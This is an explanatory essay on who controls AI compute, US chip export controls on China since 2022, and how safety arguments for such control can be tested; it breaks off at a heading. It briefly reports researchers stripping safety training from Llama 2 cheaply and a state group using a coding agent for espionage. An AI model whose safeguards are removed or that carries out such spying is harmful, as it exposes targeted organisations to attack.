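# Control of AI compute by leading states and firms, and the safety arguments used to justify it

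## Who holds AI compute, and how control over it is justified

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, often tens of thousands in one installation, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Building a frontier model (a model at or near the highest general capability available at the time) requires a great deal of it. A handful of American companies own most AI compute, and China is a distant second. The American companies rely on a few suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

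Governments and firms have begun to use this position to restrict access to advanced chips and models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in June 2026 it required the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. AI companies have also withheld some of their models from the general public.

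The usual reason given for restricting access to AI compute is the safety rationale, the claim that AI might help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, escape human control, or give a rival army an edge. The necessity argument is the stronger claim that the danger leaves no acceptable alternative to the restriction. People can make either claim sincerely even when it serves their interests, so both need to be checked case by case.

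### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and once someone publishes them, nobody can recall the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute, by contrast, is hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties of compute that matter for governing AI: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and others worked at universities and policy institutes.

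AI compute is detectable because a large training run needs a building the size of several football fields, with cooling, permits and a grid connection. As some practical evidence of this, the database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which relies on satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites by September 2026. But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what runs inside. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding this out requires the owner to monitor customers and report on them, which raises privacy problems.

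Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Customers who use chips remotely depend on the holder's permission. An operator can also cut off a hacker who has broken in to use its chips, but nobody can take back a file that a hacker has copied.

That contrast points to a weakness in the whole approach, because training itself produces a file. The file contains the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and running one copy takes far less compute than training the model did. Control over chips therefore works best before training ends, and much less well once thieves copy the weights or the developer publishes them, which makes the model open-weight. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who stripped the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. They also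 note that better algorithms reduce, year by year, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The most advanced models keep improving too, so chip controls can slow developers trying to catch up with them while doing little to limit access to last year's capabilities.

As for quantifiability, officials can count chips and read their specifications, which they can't do with talent. US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

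TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard reference chip since 2022, performs at its peak about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800. (The 989 leaves out "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed.)

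The score multiplies speed by bit length because chips trade precision for speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rough rule that halving the precision doubles the throughput. The H100 manages about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and 1,979 × 8 is nearly the same as its score at 16 bits, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the faster format.

However, TPP measures only arithmetic, while serving a model to users also depends on memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit based only on TPP would not capture most of that difference.

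### Who holds it

Most public figures on the distribution of compute come from Epoch AI, a research institute that uses records such as company accounts and customs data. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, converting other chips to H100s by their peak 8-bit speed. The main sources are the overview of chips already cited, *Geopolitics of AI* for countries, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for developers.

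| Stage | Who holds it | How much | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All | Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon; November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all | Leading-edge AI chips, whoever designed them; November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | Most | High-bandwidth memory for AI chips; November 2026 | Epoch AI |
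| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Over 66% | AI computing capacity in use; late 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud and data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% | AI compute by owner; late 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | About 6.1 million H100-equivalents | Sum of median estimates of compute used; December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Country | United States | 72% | AI compute since 2022, by where it ended up; October 2026 | Epoch AI |
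| Country | China | About 10% | The same, including chips that China makes itself | Epoch AI |

Nvidia accounts for two thirds of the capacity but only about half of the chips by number, because its chips are more powerful than average. Among the developers, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the most compute, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million. The plausible range for DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million, however, so their order is uncertain. Anthropic is next with 1.19 million, followed by Meta's laboratory with just under a million and SpaceXAI with about 0.6 million.

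These developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the global total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If that count and Epoch's refer to about the same date, the five use a bit over a third. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, which could in principle cut them off, as could a government with authority over those companies. Google, by contrast, holds around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* About three quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed itself, though it relies on TSMC to manufacture them.

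The country figures are less certain than the company figures. An Epoch AI count of large computing clusters in May 2025 put the United States' share at about three quarters and China's at 15%. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that two countries control about 90% of the compute behind frontier systems. Smuggling makes all of these figures less certain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. Estimates based on customs records may well miss part of that.

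Location is also a poor guide to control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems serve remote users through the cloud, so a customer in one country may be using a machine in another. An American company that runs a data centre in Asia is subject to the US government as well as the host government. Counting compute by location therefore probably understates American control.

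Denying a buyer new AI chips works quickly because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that growth is steady, chips sold in the last nine months make up about half of all the AI compute ever sold. A buyer cut off from new sales keeps its old machines, but its share of the world's stock halves in nine months.

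### The legal tools

The United States controls AI compute mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

- An export licence is BIS's permission to send a controlled item to a particular country, buyer or use. BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Most ordinary goods need none.
- A deemed export happens without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to China (permanent residents are exempt). The June 2026 order likewise covered foreign nationals inside the United States.
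- The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may need an American licence although it never comes near America.
- The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals. Anyone who wants to supply them with goods under US jurisdiction needs a licence, and BIS often refuses by default. The Chinese firm Huawei has been on the list since 2019.
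- An is-informed letter tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given product or destination. It takes effect at once, without public rulemaking, and outsiders may learn of it only if the company discloses it.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual US rules on public comment and court review of agency action. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, but a company that simply thinks BIS has made a bad decision has few ways to challenge it.

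### Hubs, denial and watching

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have the best-known theory of how such positions become power. Their paper *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) starts from a finding of network research that large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than anyone else. A state with authority over a hub can cut an adversary out of the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also read what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after the prison design in which one guard can watch every cell.

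On their account, a state needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give it orders, not just ownership. In financial messaging, one of their two cases, the United States and its allies have had both, so they can watch other countries and exclude them as long as they agree with each other. On the internet, the other case, the United States could watch other countries because it could oblige companies to hand over data, but it couldn't exclude them because it had no institution that could make companies disconnect a country.

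Farrell and Newman were disputing the more optimistic view of Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had argued that networks have many possible hubs, that dependence usually runs both ways, and that imbalances shrink over time as others fill the gaps. So far, AI compute looks more like Farrell and Newman's picture. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just market leadership. ASML and TSMC easily meet that standard. Nvidia's case is less clear. Fishman puts its share of the AI chip market at more than 85%, while Epoch puts its share of capacity in use at two thirds. Epoch's total includes the chips Google makes largely for itself.

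The two tightest chokepoints, ASML and TSMC, aren't American, which is awkward for Washington. BIS can give orders to Nvidia directly, but its control over ASML and TSMC depends on the foreign direct product rule and on Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation. Keohane and Nye's expectation may yet come true. Huawei now builds its chips through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Sastry and colleagues had warned that denial gives China a stronger motive to build a supply chain free of American parts. China also has its own chokepoints, since it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths.

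Control of compute can be used to monitor AI use as well as to deny access, though monitoring gets less attention. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since revoked) told the Commerce Department to make them check the identity of foreigners who rented enough to train a very large model. Developers can see even more than cloud companies. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 Anthropic caught a state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could catch the group because it was using a model on Anthropic's own service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own chips, no developer could have noticed.

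### Coercion and consent

Control by coercion works through denial, penalty or threat. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some with no presence in America. European governments protested, but the companies still had to choose between doing business with Iran and keeping access to the dollar system.

Control by consent is control that others accept in return for access, protection or a share of the benefits. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let inspectors into their civil reactors in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. They give up some freedom, but they signed the treaty and have a say in how the inspectorate runs.

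Real arrangements mix consent and coercion. A government that accepts American conditions on its data centres because it can't otherwise buy chips has consented only in a limited sense. A fair test is what it could do if it refused. Its agreement is meaningful if it could buy from other suppliers or build at home at a tolerable cost, but closer to coercion if it has no alternative.

Control over compute gives its holder power even when the holder uses it gently. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own proposals, central authority over compute could help companies capture their regulator, help governments suppress dissent, and entrench existing inequalities. Remote "kill switches" in chips would also create a security vulnerability. In early 2024, they thought control over computation was still "fairly widely distributed", despite the narrow supply chain. That assessment is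 less reassuring now, because ownership has become more concentrated without any regulator ordering it. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners' share of AI compute rose from 63% to 71% between early 2024 and late 2025.

### When danger justifies control

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of the argument from danger in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They call the process securitisation. Someone with standing, typically a senior official, declares that an issue threatens the survival of something people value, such as a state or an economy. The speaker then claims that the threat justifies acting outside normal politics, for instance in secret or without the usual legislative steps. The attempt succeeds, moving the issue out of ordinary politics, only if the relevant audience accepts this claim.

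Warning of catastrophe does not by itself make a measure securitization, as Buzan and his co-authors use the term. A licensing rule with a published draft and a comment period is normal regulation, even if its preamble contains such a warning. An order that binds a company on the day it arrives, with no public reasons, is much closer to securitization.

They deliberately leave open whether the threat exists. Their theory covers who gets to call something a threat and what the label then permits, and they generally preferred to see issues return to ordinary debate. But some threats are real, and a theory that offers no way to distinguish them from pretexts is of limited use to decision-makers. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd addresses this problem by adapting just war theory to ask when securitisation is morally permissible.

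Under her criteria, emergency measures may begin only in response to an objective threat to the survival of something that deserves defending. Whether it deserves defending depends, for her, on basic human needs. Whoever invokes the threat must sincerely intend to address it. The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and the measures must be more likely to succeed than less harmful options. Once under way, they must address only that threat, do as little harm as possible, respect basic rights, and stop when the threat has passed.

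Courts separately developed a similar test, called proportionality, which began in German law and spread to the European Union, Canada and elsewhere. A judge asks whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim, whether it is suited to that aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. Floyd's criteria and the legal test overlap enough to be combined into five questions. The following sections apply all five to each case, whether the controller is the US government, the Chinese government or a company.

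1. Is the threat real? This is Floyd's objective threat and the courts' legitimate aim. Incidents count as evidence, and so do tests and a worked-out account of how the harm would come about. The espionage campaign of 2025 is evidence of that kind for cyberattack. On the other hand, Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some developers' warnings about their own models double as advertising, so a warning from an interested party needs outside confirmation.
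2. Does the control reduce it? A chip rule that smugglers evade, or a ban on a model whose equivalent anyone can download, may leave a real danger where it was.
3. Is a milder measure available? The comparison is with things like reporting duties, customer checks or limits on particular uses. Sastry and colleagues would keep compute controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, and would leave small-scale computing alone.
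4. Is it applied evenly? Floyd's demand for sincerity is hard to test directly, since nobody can look inside an official's head, but conduct gives some indication. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Hartlauer* (2009) that a restriction is suited to its aim only if it pursues that aim consistently and systematically. A government that calls a chip too dangerous for one buyer and sells it to a similar one for a fee has some explaining to do.
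5. Can it be reviewed and ended? Floyd requires an end once the threat is gone. Sastry and colleagues ask for a review of controls at least every year, with procedural safeguards that include public notice and comment.

The courts' last step, weighing burden against benefit, has no separate question. The third question covers most of it, because how mild or harsh a measure is depends on the burden it places on the people subject to it.

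If the threat used to justify a restriction on compute isn't real, the safety rationale and the argument that the restriction is necessary both fail. If a milder measure would work, only the necessity argument fails, and the restriction may still be one of several defensible choices. Uneven application doesn't prove anything by itself, but it is a reason to look for another motive, such as market share.

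The hardest cases are likely to be those in which a government says the threat is real but the proof is classified. Outsiders can't check that claim, but they can find out whether an independent court or legislative committee with the right clearances has seen the evidence and had the power to overrule the government.

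## US chip controls on China since 2022

The United States restricts China's access to finished AI chips, the machines that make chips, and the work of American engineers. BIS imposed these restrictions in a single rule on 7 October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. In January 2026 it partly reversed course and began to license sales of Nvidia's H200, whose computing power is more than three times the 2022 threshold.

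### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip met both of two thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800 on a measure that BIS named total processing performance (TPP) a year later. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The second threshold was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links waste much of a cluster's speed. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for AI training at the time, narrowly met both thresholds, with a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 far exceeded them.

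BIS reviewed most licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice came close to a ban. It also required licences for weaker chips if the seller knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer, which it defined as a system capable of 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision within about 1,200 cubic metres.

BIS added some chipmaking machines to its control list. Suppliers of any other item under US jurisdiction needed a licence if they knew it would help a factory in China make advanced chips. BIS counted as advanced any processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, but those for factories owned by American or allied companies could be reviewed case by case.

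The restrictions on people went further than those on goods. "US persons" needed a licence to deliver or service equipment for these factories, even equipment with nothing American in it. Ambrose (2022) notes in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that the term includes green-card holders as well as citizens. BIS already had the power to stop Americans from supporting foreign weapons programmes, but this power had generally applied only when the person knew about the weapons. BIS now treated help with advanced chipmaking as possible support for such programmes, whether or not the person knew of any link to weapons.

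BIS reached foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule. Suppose that a Chinese company designs an AI chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. The sale needs an American licence if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Does the chip exceed the performance limits?
2. Did its maker use specified American technology or software, or a plant with a major component that derives from them?
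3. Does the seller know that the chip is going to China, or into a computer that is?

Practically every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so the second question excludes almost none of them. BIS claimed jurisdiction over a wider range of foreign-made goods in dealings with 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centres and the surveillance companies SenseTime and Megvii.

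The rule took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October. BIS did not seek public comments beforehand, citing an "urgent need", but accepted them until 12 December. It gave foreign companies that assemble and test chips in China for customers elsewhere until April 2023 to adjust.

### Chips designed to fit

Because the 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could comply by lowering one of them. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second or less. The H800 kept the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic.

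In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting the power of one restricted chip by combining several smaller ones. A data-centre chip now came under control if it met any of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
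- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit. Its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, also below the 3.2 limit. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". H20 exports did not require a licence for another sixteen months.

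The H20 was slower at arithmetic than the H100 but had faster memory, which suited it to serving finished models to users. In December 2024, BIS banned sales to China of advanced high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. The ban did not cover memory already built into an H20. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* identifies the main targets as Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer best able to produce them. BIS also extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List.

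By then, SMIC had shown that the tool controls did not fully prevent advanced chipmaking either. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, well past the 14-nanometre limit. CSIS explains that SMIC used older lithography machines and split each fine pattern into several coarser exposures. This works, but the extra exposures raise costs and the chance of errors.

### From military use to the largest possible lead

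BIS justified the 2022 rule by writing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS argued that controls aimed only at military buyers were failing because of "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between its commercial and defence industries, which meant that a seller often couldn't tell where a chip would end up.

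Three weeks earlier, Sullivan (2022) had described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but he said this was no longer enough for advanced chips and that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export controls, called the speech "transformational" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, shows that Sullivan was expanding an existing idea, since earlier policy had already restricted some commercial technology to protect an American advantage.

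The two reasons are compatible if general computing power is itself a military asset, as Sullivan evidently believed, but they justify different amounts of control. Someone worried about nuclear simulations can identify which machines matter and check whether China still gets them. Wanting the largest possible lead is a reason to restrict any chip that helps any Chinese developer.

Later officials put more weight on AI leadership itself. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration described denying adversaries advanced AI compute as a matter of both "geostrategic competition and national security". Six months later it defended selling some of that compute to China, also citing American leadership. In 2022, neither BIS nor Sullivan had made the separate argument that a lead would make AI development itself safer.

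### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July officials said they would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, as Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them.

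President Trump made a larger concession in December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for 25% of an unspecified sum. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800, which is nearly seven times that of the H20.

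BIS changed its rules to match on 15 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That includes the H200 but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which has a TPP of around 36,000. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity that goes to American customers for domestic use; exports may not reduce the supply available to Americans; buyers must have screening procedures; and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

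The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* adds that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips, had not let them in.

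Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter to 25 October.

Letting in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would increase China's stock of AI compute by nearly a third. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an H200 counts as roughly one. For most of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China.

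### Selling a restricted chip for a fee

The administration collects the 25% fee as an import tariff because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with an export licence and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings it to the United States for the compulsory test and pays the tariff before it can go to China.

The statute behind the tariff lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Formally, then, the danger is that the United States depends too much on foreign chips, although these chips leave the country again after testing. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether the statute allows this tariff. It notes that the tariff exempts many if not all chips used in the United States, which suggests that the purpose is to collect a fee. Supporters can reply that the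 tariff encourages domestic production, because Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips in the United States. The service found no court decisions interpreting the ban on licence fees.

The fee also weakens the original security case. If an H200 would help a Chinese laboratory design missiles, it will do so whether or not the US Treasury has collected a quarter of the price. The fee is the same for an online retailer as for a company with close ties to the army, so it does not make buyers weigh the damage, as a pollution tax can for small harms that add up. Any protection has to come from the customer checks and the volume limit, which would work just as well without a fee.

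The administration replies that the sales serve security because they keep China dependent on American technology. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling the H20, which he called Nvidia's fourth-best chip, by saying that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, said in January 2026 that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

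The controls could plausibly help Huawei compete with Nvidia. Developers who use Nvidia chips write software for Nvidia's platform, and switching is expensive. If the controls force them to switch to Huawei, Huawei gets their money and bug reports, and may eventually sell a competitive system to the rest of the world.

Whether the argument works depends on what limits Huawei. If Huawei could make more chips but lacks customers, each H200 sold takes business away from it. But the evidence on production suggests that Huawei can already sell everything it makes and is limited by a shortage of factory capacity and memory, in which case H200 sales add to China's compute. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to stop the sales, and chips already exported will keep working for years. Beijing seems to have understood the plan and is resisting it.

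### What the controls have changed

Huawei's output is the most direct measure of the chipmaking controls' effect. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, compared it with Nvidia's by multiplying each company's estimated chip production by the chips' performance. He put Huawei's total at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and forecast that it would fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips improve faster. McGuire favours the controls, but his 2025 figure is close to Epoch AI's 6%.

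In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a think tank that also favours the controls, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI compute as China in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to 1.2 to 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on how much China would buy and on the number format used to compare chips.

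These ratios cover one year's new chips and assume ideal enforcement. According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much of the AI compute sold since 2022 as China does. China's share includes smuggled chips and chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules.

Estimates of chip smuggling into China are imprecise. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute is narrower but still wide, and its median is far more than legal H200 sales have supplied.

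The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The patterns support earlier claims by US officials but don't prove smuggling, because a Chinese company could have rented the chips in another country.

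Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to having less training compute than its leading competitors. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a lot of compute to research. When BIS moved to restrict rented compute abroad in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Executives may exaggerate a shortage to get looser rules, but DeepSeek's admission in a technical report is harder to explain that way.

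Even so, Chinese models are not far behind. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long the best Chinese model takes to match an American model's score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gave a similar gap of four to eight months between open-weight models and the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

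If compute doubles about every nine months, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute is a little over two years behind, but the measured lag of Chinese models is about a third of that. Chinese developers have evidently made up much of the difference, for example through better algorithms, by learning from published research and the outputs of American models, or by concentrating scarce chips on a few training runs. They may also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, in which case the real lag is longer. Nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls, so the lag alone doesn't show whether the controls worked.

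### Whether compute measures the danger

In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that the United States is controlling the wrong thing. They use "LLM mirage" for the belief that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much compute went into it. LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots.

Gupta and Reddie first object that many military uses of AI need little compute. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is designed to train models to identify radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. No plausible chip limit would prevent either. Gupta and Reddie add that Chinese companies trained strong general models,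 including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules.

The DeepSeek example is weaker than the others. DeepSeek trained on the H800, which was legal to sell to China only because BIS had relied on link speed in 2022. That is a good reason to distrust that threshold, but it doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

The second objection is political. Gupta and Reddie argue that US officials never defined which uses of AI count as weaponisation, so they had no test that a rule change had to pass. When chip companies and diplomats objected to a limit, the debate turned to competitiveness, and officials changed the limit. Gupta and Reddie cite the H200 decision and the 2025 withdrawal of a wider licensing plan for other countries. Events since then fit their account well.

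Gupta and Reddie propose to define the danger by an AI system's effects, though they don't claim that compute is irrelevant. A system would count as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it, or could immediately use it, to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make either substantially easier. Independent evaluators would test combinations of data, algorithms and chips on tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and BIS would base its limits on the results. They acknowledge that developers could game such tests and that companies with privileged access to testing could gain an advantage.

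The scheme's tests might also show that a dangerous system runs on ordinary gaming chips. BIS would then have to control products that millions of people own, or accept that export controls can't stop that system. For drone guidance, it would probably have to accept that export controls won't work.

Defenders of the controls reply that the policy was never meant to deny China any single model. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on compute governance, argued in a 2025 RAND commentary that China would keep producing competitive models, and that America's advantage lay in how widely it could use AI. A country with seven times the compute can run about seven times as many copies of a similar model. If AI agents do research, write software or search for vulnerabilities, the country with more of them can get more done.

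This answer explains how a short lag and a large compute gap can exist together, and it makes the controls look more effective than benchmark comparisons do. But it fits Sullivan's aim much better than the reasons given in the 2022 rule. A military gets priority access to its country's chips, and two million H100-equivalents are surely enough for weapons simulations and targeting software. Limits on total compute mostly affect the civilian economy and any military activities that need AI on a very large scale, such as a sustained cyber campaign.

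### The five questions

The military threat is real, at least in part. BIS could cite China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in two supercomputers that US officials believed were supporting nuclear weapons work. BIS had much less evidence that chips for commercial AI were reaching the army, and relied on China's general policy of military-civil fusion to make that argument.

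The controls reduce dangers that grow with the amount of AI in use, because Huawei can't replace the missing chips and smugglers have replaced only some of them. But the controls make almost no difference for small weapons systems.

Before 2022, BIS tried a milder measure, licensing by military end use, and had a fair argument that it was failing. Case-by-case sales of the H200 are a newer milder measure. If customer checks and a volume limit make those sales safe, a near-ban on chips of that class is unnecessary. If they don't, the administration is allowing sales that conflict with its own rationale for the controls. Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, recommend voluntary cooperation among allies as the best route to American security. This would make the controls less coercive towards partners such as the Netherlands, though not towards China.

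The government has applied the controls unevenly. In April 2025 it treated a chip with a TPP of 2,368 as too risky to sell without a licence, and by December it was ready to allow the sale of one with nearly seven times that score. Officials' reasons had more to do with the position of American companies than with any change in China's armed forces. Blackwell chips remain barred, so the government hasn't given up the security rationale, but it hasn't explained why its earlier, much lower limit was wrong.

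The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not respond to comments on the 2022 chip rules until it revised them a year later, and companies have little chance of overturning its decisions in court. The controls have no expiry date. Neither BIS nor Sullivan said in 2022 what China would have to do, or how large the US lead would have to be, for the United States to lift them.

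## The argument that a secure lead buys safety

US officials justified the 2022 chip controls by citing what China's army might do with the chips and the value of American leadership in general. AI developers often give a different reason for keeping China behind: a country with a comfortable lead can be more careful. It can delay a model that looks dangerous, test it for longer, or spend more of its compute on safety research, all of which a country with a rival close behind may feel unable to do. If this is right, export controls make AI accidents less likely, which would benefit people in China too.

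The main recent version of the argument is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying American models, and its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it has done neither. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese Communist Party uses them for surveillance, hacking and influence abroad.

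### Anthropic's five premises

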